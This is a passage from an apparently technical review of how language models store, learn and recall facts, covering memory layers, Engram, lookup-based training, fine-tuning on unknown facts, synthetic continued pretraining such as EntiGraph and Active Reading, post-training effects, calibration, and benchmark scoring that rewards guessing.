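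A wrong lookup seems to do little harm on average. When the program fetched blocks from clusters other than the closest, the model still performed at least as well overall as the model without memories. But when the researchers cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They present cutting off access as a possible way to remove private data, although it removes a whole topic at a time. They didn't report whether the model then declined to answer or gave wrong numbers.

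### Looking up the last few words

Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University, uses the text itself as the address. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, take the last two and the last three tokens at each position and convert each sequence into row numbers in large tables with a hash function. The model reads those rows and computes a gate between 0 and 1:

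gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the model's current vector, k is a vector computed from the rows, d is their dimension, and σ is the logistic function. The model scales both vectors before comparing them. The gate is close to 1 when the rows fit the context, which lets their content through, and it can block rows that don't fit, perhaps because two different phrases share a row. Engram can therefore ignore a bad match, while the basic memory layer has no way to do so.

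The team trained four models, each with 3.8 billion active weights, on the same 262 billion tokens, so training each one took about the same compute.

| Model | Total weights | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 | 48.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 | 57.4 |
| Engram, 5.7 billion in memory | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 60.4 |
| Engram, 18.5 billion in memory | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 60.6 |

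Both kinds of extra weights beat the dense model easily. But at the same total size, Engram's advantage over mixture of experts was 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which could be chance. Its advantage was 5 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookup frees early layers from recognising common names and phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

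When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram, the lookup memory in their trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram holds most of the model's factual knowledge. However, the model was never trained without Engram. If it relied on the lookup to recognise names, its factual scores would collapse even if other layers stored the facts.

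Engram is also poorly suited to names like Morvik. A three-token address may cover only the end of a rare surname, and a question that describes Morvik without naming her would lead to different rows.

The design lets a model use a large memory table with little slowdown. The tokens alone determine which rows of the table the model needs, so a program can fetch them in advance from ordinary computer memory instead of scarce GPU memory. Adding a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

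### Hiding facts from the loss

In all the designs above, memorising facts still lowers the model's loss. Zhao and colleagues removed this incentive for facts they had put in a database. They call the result a large memory language model.

First, GPT-4o marked facts in 1,000 documents. The team filtered these annotations and used them to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which then annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. The Llama model extracted 54.6 million facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Edda Morvik", "birthplace" and "Tromsø". It also inserted a query for each fact just before the fact appears in the text.

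For example, one training sentence begins "Edda Morvik was born in" and continues with a query for her birthplace, the returned value "Tromsø", and the original word "Tromsø". Training uses the usual next-token loss on every token except those in the returned value.

The model learns to write the query and use the result, but it gets no direct training in predicting "Tromsø" without help, because the answer is already in the text by the time it has to predict the original word. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues.

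The researchers trained small models from scratch with and without queries. These are the results for the version with 382 million weights, with Llama 2 for comparison. The FActScore here includes a penalty for short answers, and T-REx is a test of completing factual sentences.

| Model | FActScore | Claims per biography | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Trained with queries | 31.9 | 33.7 | 58.1 |
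| Trained with queries, database off | 12.8 | – | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 33.9 | 60.5 |

The model with queries did almost as well as one 18 times its size, and it didn't raise its score by saying less. It also predicted new Wikipedia text better, even when it had to write its own queries and use whatever the database returned. It had an advantage over Llama 2, though, because the facts in its database came from Wikipedia, which FActScore uses to check claims.

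Even with the database, about two-thirds of the claims lacked support. Some errors come from the database, since the annotating model can extract a fact wrongly. Others come from the search, which accepts any entry whose similarity to the query is at least 0.6. If the database lists where Morvik died but not where she was born, a search for her birthplace might return the town where she died. If no entry is similar enough, the program returns nothing, but this alone doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know". The low scores with the database off suggest that the model makes many false claims when it has to continue without a retrieved fact.

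The clearest advantage is that it is easier to change what the model knows. If a museum gets a new director, a developer can change one entry. To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After deleting the entries for 5% of the data, they found no statistically significant difference between the model and one that had never trained on those facts. Its performance on everything else stayed the same, while a leading method that changes the weights made the model worse at other tasks.

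The database holds only facts that fit into an entity, a relation and a value, so it can't hold, for example, an explanation of how a plant spreads. Queries also add tokens, which makes training and use more expensive. The team trained models with at most 382 million weights on Wikipedia alone, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on messy web text.

### Why most developers add search afterwards

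Most assistants that can search the web learn to do so after pretraining. This is easier because a developer can add search to a finished model and replace either part later. The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) describes a method called REPLUG that places retrieved documents in the input of a model whose weights the developer can't access. Building lookups into pretraining means annotating a corpus, running a search for every chunk of it or writing new GPU software, and a mistake could spoil an expensive run. Berges and colleagues acknowledge that memory layers still need substantial engineering before large-scale use, partly because chips and dense models have developed together.

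Giving a model documents only after training also brings large gains. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights without retrieval, then gave them five retrieved passages with each test question. For the larger models, 72% to 92% of the improvement in predicting the right answer remained when the passages came from text the model had already trained on. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model familiar text again, which fits the finding that models often store facts they can't recall.

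A small collection, with about as many tokens as the model has weights, was also enough for most of the gain. But this is weak evidence about rare facts, because the collections were random samples of web text, and a sample of 3 billion tokens would probably leave out the one page about Morvik. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure hallucination.

The argument for building lookups in from the start is that an ordinary model may use documents badly. When Pouransari and colleagues gave their ordinary 410-million-weight model passages from its training corpus, its score on the knowledge tests fell from 38.5% to 38.1%. Wikipedia passages raised it to 41.6%, while the trained memories reached 44.5% with less extra compute. However, these were small models without post-training, and the researchers expect a better search system to work well with assistants.

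Zhao and colleagues compared their method with retrieval added after pretraining, using models with 355 million weights. Retrieval did worse on biographies, with a FActScore of 20.1 against 23.9, but better on T-REx, with 75.8% against 58.7%. The comparison may be unfair to retrieval, because the scores listed for its starting model match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text, and not those of the team's own ordinary model. These results don't settle whether learning to look facts up during pretraining prevents more false statements than learning it later.

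Memories can also be added after training has started. Pouransari and colleagues got slightly better results when they added memories halfway through training than when they trained the model and memories together from the start. They also attached memories to finished models from other developers. This raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%, though training the memories took another 1.1 trillion tokens.

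A developer can also combine the two approaches. The 410-million-weight model scored 45.7% with both Wikipedia passages and trained memories, more than with either alone. The combination could help because the memories supply facts that the search misses and the search supplies facts that changed after training.

The published tests of these designs used models much smaller than today's leading assistants. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large released models that Cheng and colleagues cite, get their extra capacity from mixture of experts. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading commercial models contain a trained memory.

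## Are new facts better taught by continued pretraining or by fine-tuning?

A developer can also add facts to a finished model by training it further. Suppose the model has no information about Edda Morvik, and the developer wants to teach it what is on the museum's page about her. The developer could use supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, such as "Where was Edda Morvik born?" with the answer "Tromsø", or continued pretraining on documents, such as the page itself.

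Both methods train the model to predict the next token, but fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer, while continued pretraining computes it on every token of the document. A fine-tuning set may also be much smaller, with only a few thousand short examples. By comparison, *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists continued-pretraining projects in fields such as medicine, law and code that used between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens.

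### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted fine-tuning examples by how well the model already knew the answer. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples. For 36% of the facts, none of these 170 answers was right, and they classed these facts as "unknown". They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right with only some, and "weakly known" if only random samples were right.

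They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test performance generally peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples barely reduced performance. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the worse it did on the test.

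A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on facts the model had known well and on types of question that didn't appear in the training set. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point.

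Gekhman and colleagues tested three remedies: stopping early, removing the unknown examples, and replacing their answers with "I don't know". The table shows results per 100 test questions for a training set in which half the facts were unknown. These results were calculated from the reported accuracy and share of questions answered.

| Answer given for unknown facts in training | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
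|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The "I don't know" labels removed more than half of the false answers, along with a few correct ones. But none of the three remedies helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, because each works by keeping the model from learning most or all of them.

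### A learned way of guessing

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for how a fine-tuned model responds when it doesn't know the answer. Early in training, the model can't connect each unfamiliar question to its own answer, but it can lower the loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. The researchers call such an answer a "blind guess" and predict that the model will give it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. If the training set contains many Norwegians whom the model doesn't know, and most were born in Oslo, the blind guess for Morvik's birthplace is Oslo.

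Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When all four letters were equally common in training, the predictions approached 25% for each letter.

A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar quiz questions declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random questions instead, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity. Developers therefore need to know which facts a model lacks before they can teach it when to decline.

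### Interference between similar names

Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning on new facts can do harm. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites experiments that found the same effect in long answers and for individual claims in instruction data. The cause is less settled. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the result in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but argues that much of the damage comes from interference rather than a learned habit of guessing. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

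Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts lowered accuracy on existing ones more when the new names resembled real ones, which shouldn't happen if fine-tuning taught a general habit of guessing. They invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers by at most 4. With 10,000 facts and four degrees of similarity to real names, the losses rose with similarity from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

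Their mathematical model treats factual recall as a table in which similar names have overlapping entries. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by roughly

learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names

Because Bergadena overlaps with Milan, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. An identifier overlaps little with Milan, so learning its country barely changes Milan's scores. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

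These experiments are good evidence that interference makes models forget facts, but they don't rule out blind guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, while Kang and colleagues focused mainly on questions it couldn't answer. A single fine-tuning run could both damage what the model has stored about Milan and teach it to guess about Morvik.

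A method called self-distillation can reduce interference while still letting the model learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, adding a penalty whenever its predicted probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones. The researchers measured learning on the training questions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could use the new facts in other wordings.

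### Teaching the facts before the questions

Prereq-Tune avoids training a model to answer questions about facts it lacks by teaching it those facts first. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the original weights unchanged:

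1. A knowledge adapter learns the facts behind the fine-tuning examples from paraphrased statements or short passages.
2. With the knowledge adapter in place but frozen, a skill adapter learns to answer questions or write biographies.
3. The developer removes the knowledge adapter and keeps the skill adapter.

The facts in the first two steps can be fictitious. The researchers also trained several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same invented people, so that the skill adapter had to give whichever answer matched the knowledge adapter in place. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

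| Fine-tuning method | Correct claims in biographies | Claims per biography | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 46.4% |
| Familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 45.3% |
| Ordinary, fictitious data | 15.4% | 20.6 | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 47.9% |

The last two rows offer the most informative comparison. For biographies, both methods used the same fictitious data, which did great harm unless the model had learned the facts first. Leaving out unfamiliar subjects also gives much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Prereq-Tune produced fewer claims than ordinary fine-tuning, and making fewer claims tends to raise accuracy, but it still did best when Liu and colleagues compared models that produced similar numbers of claims.

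In its standard form, Prereq-Tune makes the model better at using knowledge it already has and discards the new facts. A developer could keep the new facts by leaving the knowledge adapter in place. In a test with new fictitious people, the model gave the answer that matched the attached knowledge adapter about 95% of the time, even though the skill adapter had never been trained on those people.

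### Why a few documents teach so little

Continued pretraining doesn't train the model to answer questions about facts it lacks, but repeating a small set of documents teaches it little. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, then gave it multiple-choice questions about them without the text. The model did worse than it had before this training. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set harms the model's general command of English, and that the documents state each fact in too few ways. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments support the second explanation, since their models memorised facts but couldn't use them to answer questions.

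Paraphrasing helps only up to a point. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2024), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues trained models based on Llama 2 on paraphrased Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues report that this brought no consistent improvement. When Yang and colleagues expanded their books to 38 million tokens of paraphrases, accuracy rose slowly. A paraphrase mostly keeps the connections the original makes, so even a hundred paraphrases of the museum's page may never discuss Tromsø from a new angle.

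### EntiGraph: writing about connections

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, expands a document in two steps before training. First, a language model lists the people, places, things and concepts in the document. For the museum's page, the list might include Morvik, Tromsø, a university and a species of moss. Second, the model receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related in the document. One text might connect Morvik with Tromsø, and another Tromsø with the university and the moss. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of varied text.

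The team used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million synthetic tokens, and trained Llama 3 8B on them for two passes, mixed with general web text. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the questions without the books, so the gain probably didn't come only from what GPT-4 already knew.

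The researchers explain the curve with a simple model in which training memorises every connection the text states and nothing else:

accuracy after t synthetic texts ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of connections that the source states directly, and C is the share that follow from combining its statements. The formula groups connections by how likely they are to appear in a new text. Group k contains a share μₖ of them, and each has a chance aₖ of appearing in each text. Accuracy rises quickly while common connections are still missing, then more slowly, and finally levels off. More synthetic text can't supply a fact that the source neither states nor implies.

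Yang and colleagues also measured false statements. They fine-tuned their models on general instructions, then asked them to summarise the books from their titles and authors. When asked for more detail, a model trained on the original books made many more false claims and hardly any more important true ones. The EntiGraph model added important true claims with only a small rise in false ones. This is evidence that synthetic expansion can reduce hallucination as well as improve recall, at least for books covered by the training text.

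### Active Reading: letting the model choose the exercises

EntiGraph uses the same kind of exercise for every document, whereas in Active Reading a language model first proposes ways to study each one, such as a timeline, a set of questions or a comparison with something familiar. The model then applies each of these to the document to produce training text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant articles, generating about 4 billion words with each method.

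| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, prompt that described the test | 66.3% |

The fourth row is close to a comparison of the two data formats, because all the synthetic methods produced the same amount of text. Questions and answers worked better than paraphrases, but accuracy levelled off as the amount of text grew. Missing facts don't explain this, since the synthetic questions covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading did. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because Active Reading texts about the same document shared less wording. They didn't test EntiGraph, citing an earlier result in which it did worse than synthetic questions.

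The results were much weaker for a larger body of facts. The articles behind the test questions made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the team added 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. Making the learning rate 30 times higher and using a larger share of general pretraining text reversed much of the decline.

With these changes, the researchers trained WikiExpert, a model with 8 billion weights, on Active Reading text for all 6 million articles. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%. Training took four passes over 1 trillion synthetic tokens and 1 trillion ordinary ones. That is 8 trillion tokens in total, more than in the entire first stage of Olmo 3's training. The model still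 failed on more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions, and Lin and colleagues didn't report how often it gave a false answer rather than refusing.

### Supplying the document instead

A developer can also put the relevant document in the prompt without changing the weights. Yang and colleagues used a search system that found the right article for 99.6% of questions, while Lin and colleagues supplied the right document directly. FinanceBench asks questions about companies' financial reports, some of which only require finding a piece of information. The table shows results for the better of the two versions of Active Reading.

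| Test | Starting model | After synthetic training | Starting model with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, questions about books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, SimpleQA questions from Wikipedia | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench, finding information | 3.9% | 66.2% | 84.7% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench, all questions | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |

Giving the model documents worked better than training in three of the four rows. The tie on the Wikipedia questions is partly due to a weak starting model, because a post-trained Llama with 70 billion weights answered 90.6% of them correctly with the documents. Training can still help a model that uses search, since the EntiGraph model scored 62.6% with the same search system, about two points more than the starting model. Answering from the weights also saves the time and computation needed to search and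 process long documents for every question.

### Forgetting and replay

Training on new documents can overwrite old knowledge, just as training on new question-answer pairs can. The usual precaution is replay, which mixes text from the original pretraining data, or similar text, into the new training data. Yang and colleagues used replay with EntiGraph. Lin and colleagues made general pretraining text 10% of their smaller training mixtures and half of the WikiExpert mixture.

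Replay seems to help models learn new facts as well as retain old ones. In one series of runs, Lin and colleagues kept the number of training steps on the test articles constant while adding more general text and more text about other Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on Natural Questions, which they used to check for forgetting, first fell and then recovered. So did accuracy on the new facts, even though text about them had shrunk to 2.5% of the mixture. The less accurate models still wrote fluent, plausible answers. One named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of an award he had received in a different year. The researchers don't know why general text helps, and the added Wikipedia text may have contributed too.

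Self-distillation also limits forgetting but doesn't need the old data, which is useful when the original corpus isn't public. Kaplan and colleagues tested it on 15,000 general instruction examples. Accuracy on a set of known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation, while the quality of the answers stayed about the same. They didn't test the method on continued pretraining with billions of tokens.

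Continued pretraining can also undo some of an assistant's post-training. Web pages and encyclopedia articles contain few examples of a program following instructions or declining to answer, so extended training on them could pull the model back towards just continuing text. The EntiGraph and Active Reading experiments don't measure this loss, because both started from base models. PretrainRL improved factual accuracy in both a base model and a post-trained one, but accuracy is only one part of an assistant's behaviour. It is safer to do continued pretraining first and instruction tuning afterwards, as Yang and colleagues did. A developer who has only the finished assistant could mix conversations into the new documents or repeat some of the post-training, and would then need to check that the model still declines to answer when it should.

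### Choosing a route

Fine-tuning works better when the model already has the facts and needs to learn how to give them. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, "maybe known" facts made the best training examples. Training only on these gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, because it improved recall of other facts the model knew less reliably. Fine-tuning can also add a limited list of new facts if the developer uses self-distillation or a similar safeguard, though the model may then recall them only when questions are worded as they were in training.

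Continued pretraining makes more sense for a stable collection of documents that users will ask about in many different ways, provided the developer has the resources to expand the documents into varied text and mix in enough general data. *Stick to What You Know* cites work that adds the relevant facts by continued pretraining before fine-tuning. This should reduce the number of fine-tuning examples that train the model to guess, but only if the model has learned the facts before fine-tuning begins. Developers can check this with the sampling test that Gekhman and colleagues used, which requires 170 answers per question.

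For facts that change often, or documents full of exact figures, including the text in the prompt with the question usually works better than either kind of training. The same applies to the museum's single page about Morvik, which is short enough to fit.

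## Do gains made in pretraining survive post-training, and how can one tell?

Most experiments on pretraining data test base models, but most people use assistants that have also gone through post-training. An assistant may fail to recall a fact it learned in pretraining. Post-training can also change how often the assistant guesses, which may hide a gain or make one appear where there is none. The evidence so far suggests that stored facts mostly survive post-training but calibration often doesn't.

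### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues measured the gap between encoded and known facts in 13 models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. For each fact, two tasks test encoding by supplying the original text. Four questions then test recall without that text, in two wordings and both directions. Every model answered each question eight times without "thinking" and eight times with it, which means writing out intermediate text before answering. On the encoding tasks, only answers given without thinking count, so that a model can't pass by working out the answer.

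| Model | Neither encoded nor recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%.

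In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. These models also gave the right answer more consistently when they thought, so the gain didn't come only from more varied guesses. The Gemma 3 models, which had to be prompted to write out their reasoning, became more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time. The ability to recall encoded facts by thinking may therefore come from post-training, though the model families also differ in size and data.

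Recall was worst for facts and question orders that were probably least common in the training text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Thinking narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. GPT-5, also without thinking, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Thinking cut that gap from 9 points to 2.

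When models chose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions and only fail to retrieve it. But some wrong options may be easy to rule out. One reverse question asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and lists "Friends Again" as an option.

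### Does pretraining matter less now?

Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains may rely less on scaling and more on helping models use what they have already encoded. Their results support this for facts from Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data and other sites often repeat. The results are weak evidence about a fact like Edda Morvik's birthplace, which appears on only one museum page.

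The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. Results on four related questions aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but requiring all four still makes recall look worse than a single question would.

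The paper's results for Gemma 3 can support the conclusion that larger models recall facts better. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the next three sizes recalled 24%, 37% and 47%. The paper instead argues that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve recall, because recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as the models got bigger. That share grew mainly because larger models left fewer facts unencoded.

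Pretraining can leave a model unable to recall a fact it has stored. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, fine-tuning on questions about other people didn't fix this, but more varied pretraining text did. Rare facts tend to appear in few wordings, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro encoded so many of them but recalled far fewer. Calderon and colleagues list adding question-and-answer pairs to pretraining data as a possible remedy.

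### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Even the encoding tasks can miss a fact, because the model still has to write the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that appear only in a model's internal activations. The researchers gave three assistant models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

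They then scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

knowledge = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the pairs, for a score of 0.375, while a probe of its internal activations did so in all eight.

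Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Such facts are hard to use. Normal generation answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and using the probe to select among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

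A pretraining change could add facts to a model without improving its answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training made these facts harder to express. They also trained their probe on about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, so it may work less well on other kinds of fact.

### What post-training leaves in place

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and saved its internal activations. They then gave it a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. If this made the model more likely to judge the false statement true, that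 position had helped supply the fact.

The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.98 to nearly 1 across seven sets of statements. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Post-training apparently kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones.

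The team also computed a "truthfulness direction", the average difference between the model's activations for true and false statements. On the post-trained models, a probe based on the base Llama model's direction worked about as well as one based on their own activations, with a difference of less than 4 points. Post-training did change the direction linked to refusing harmful requests, but refusing such requests is different from admitting ignorance, so this is little evidence about "I don't know" answers.

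These experiments used simple statements, many about well-known facts such as which country a city is in. They are good evidence that post-training doesn't reorganise factual storage on a large scale, but a small change to the weights could still make the model unable to recall a fact it had barely learned. Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know can cause such losses, particularly when the names in those facts resemble names it learned earlier.

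### What happens to calibration

A model can retain facts through post-training while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to which of its answers are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 paper, compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a form of preference training. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

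The training loss may explain why DPO can harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. The next-token loss used in pretraining favors calibrated probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. DPO only compares preferred answers with rejected ones, so it can reward probabilities that no longer match how often each answer is right.

However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can significantly degrade calibration. Label smoothing, which assigns a small share of the target probability to tokens other than the true one, reduced the damage with almost no loss of accuracy.

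Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested these models only in chat format. Comparing a base model without the chat format to an instruction-tuned model with it therefore does not separate the effect of the format from that of training.

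This loss matters most for pretraining methods that teach a model to signal doubt, such as the "I don't know" token. Later training that makes the model confident about everything could undo the effect of these methods while leaving the stored facts intact. Because the truthfulness direction survives, a developer might still be able to detect doubt from the activations when the output probabilities are misleading.

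### Why scoring rules encourage guessing

OpenAI argues that common tests encourage developers to build models that guess. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. If a model has a 20% chance of naming someone's birthplace correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a false statement.

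OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

score for answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and the guess about Oslo scores −0.6 on average, so declining is better.

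This scoring would reverse the order of the two models OpenAI compared on SimpleQA. Per 100 questions, o4-mini would score −51, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave far fewer wrong answers, would score −4. Neither model was told of a penalty before answering, so these scores may not be the best each could achieve.

OpenAI proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real assistants comes from developers' efforts to do well on such tests. The newer model declined 52% of the questions, so developers can train a model to decline questions even while most benchmarks reward guessing.

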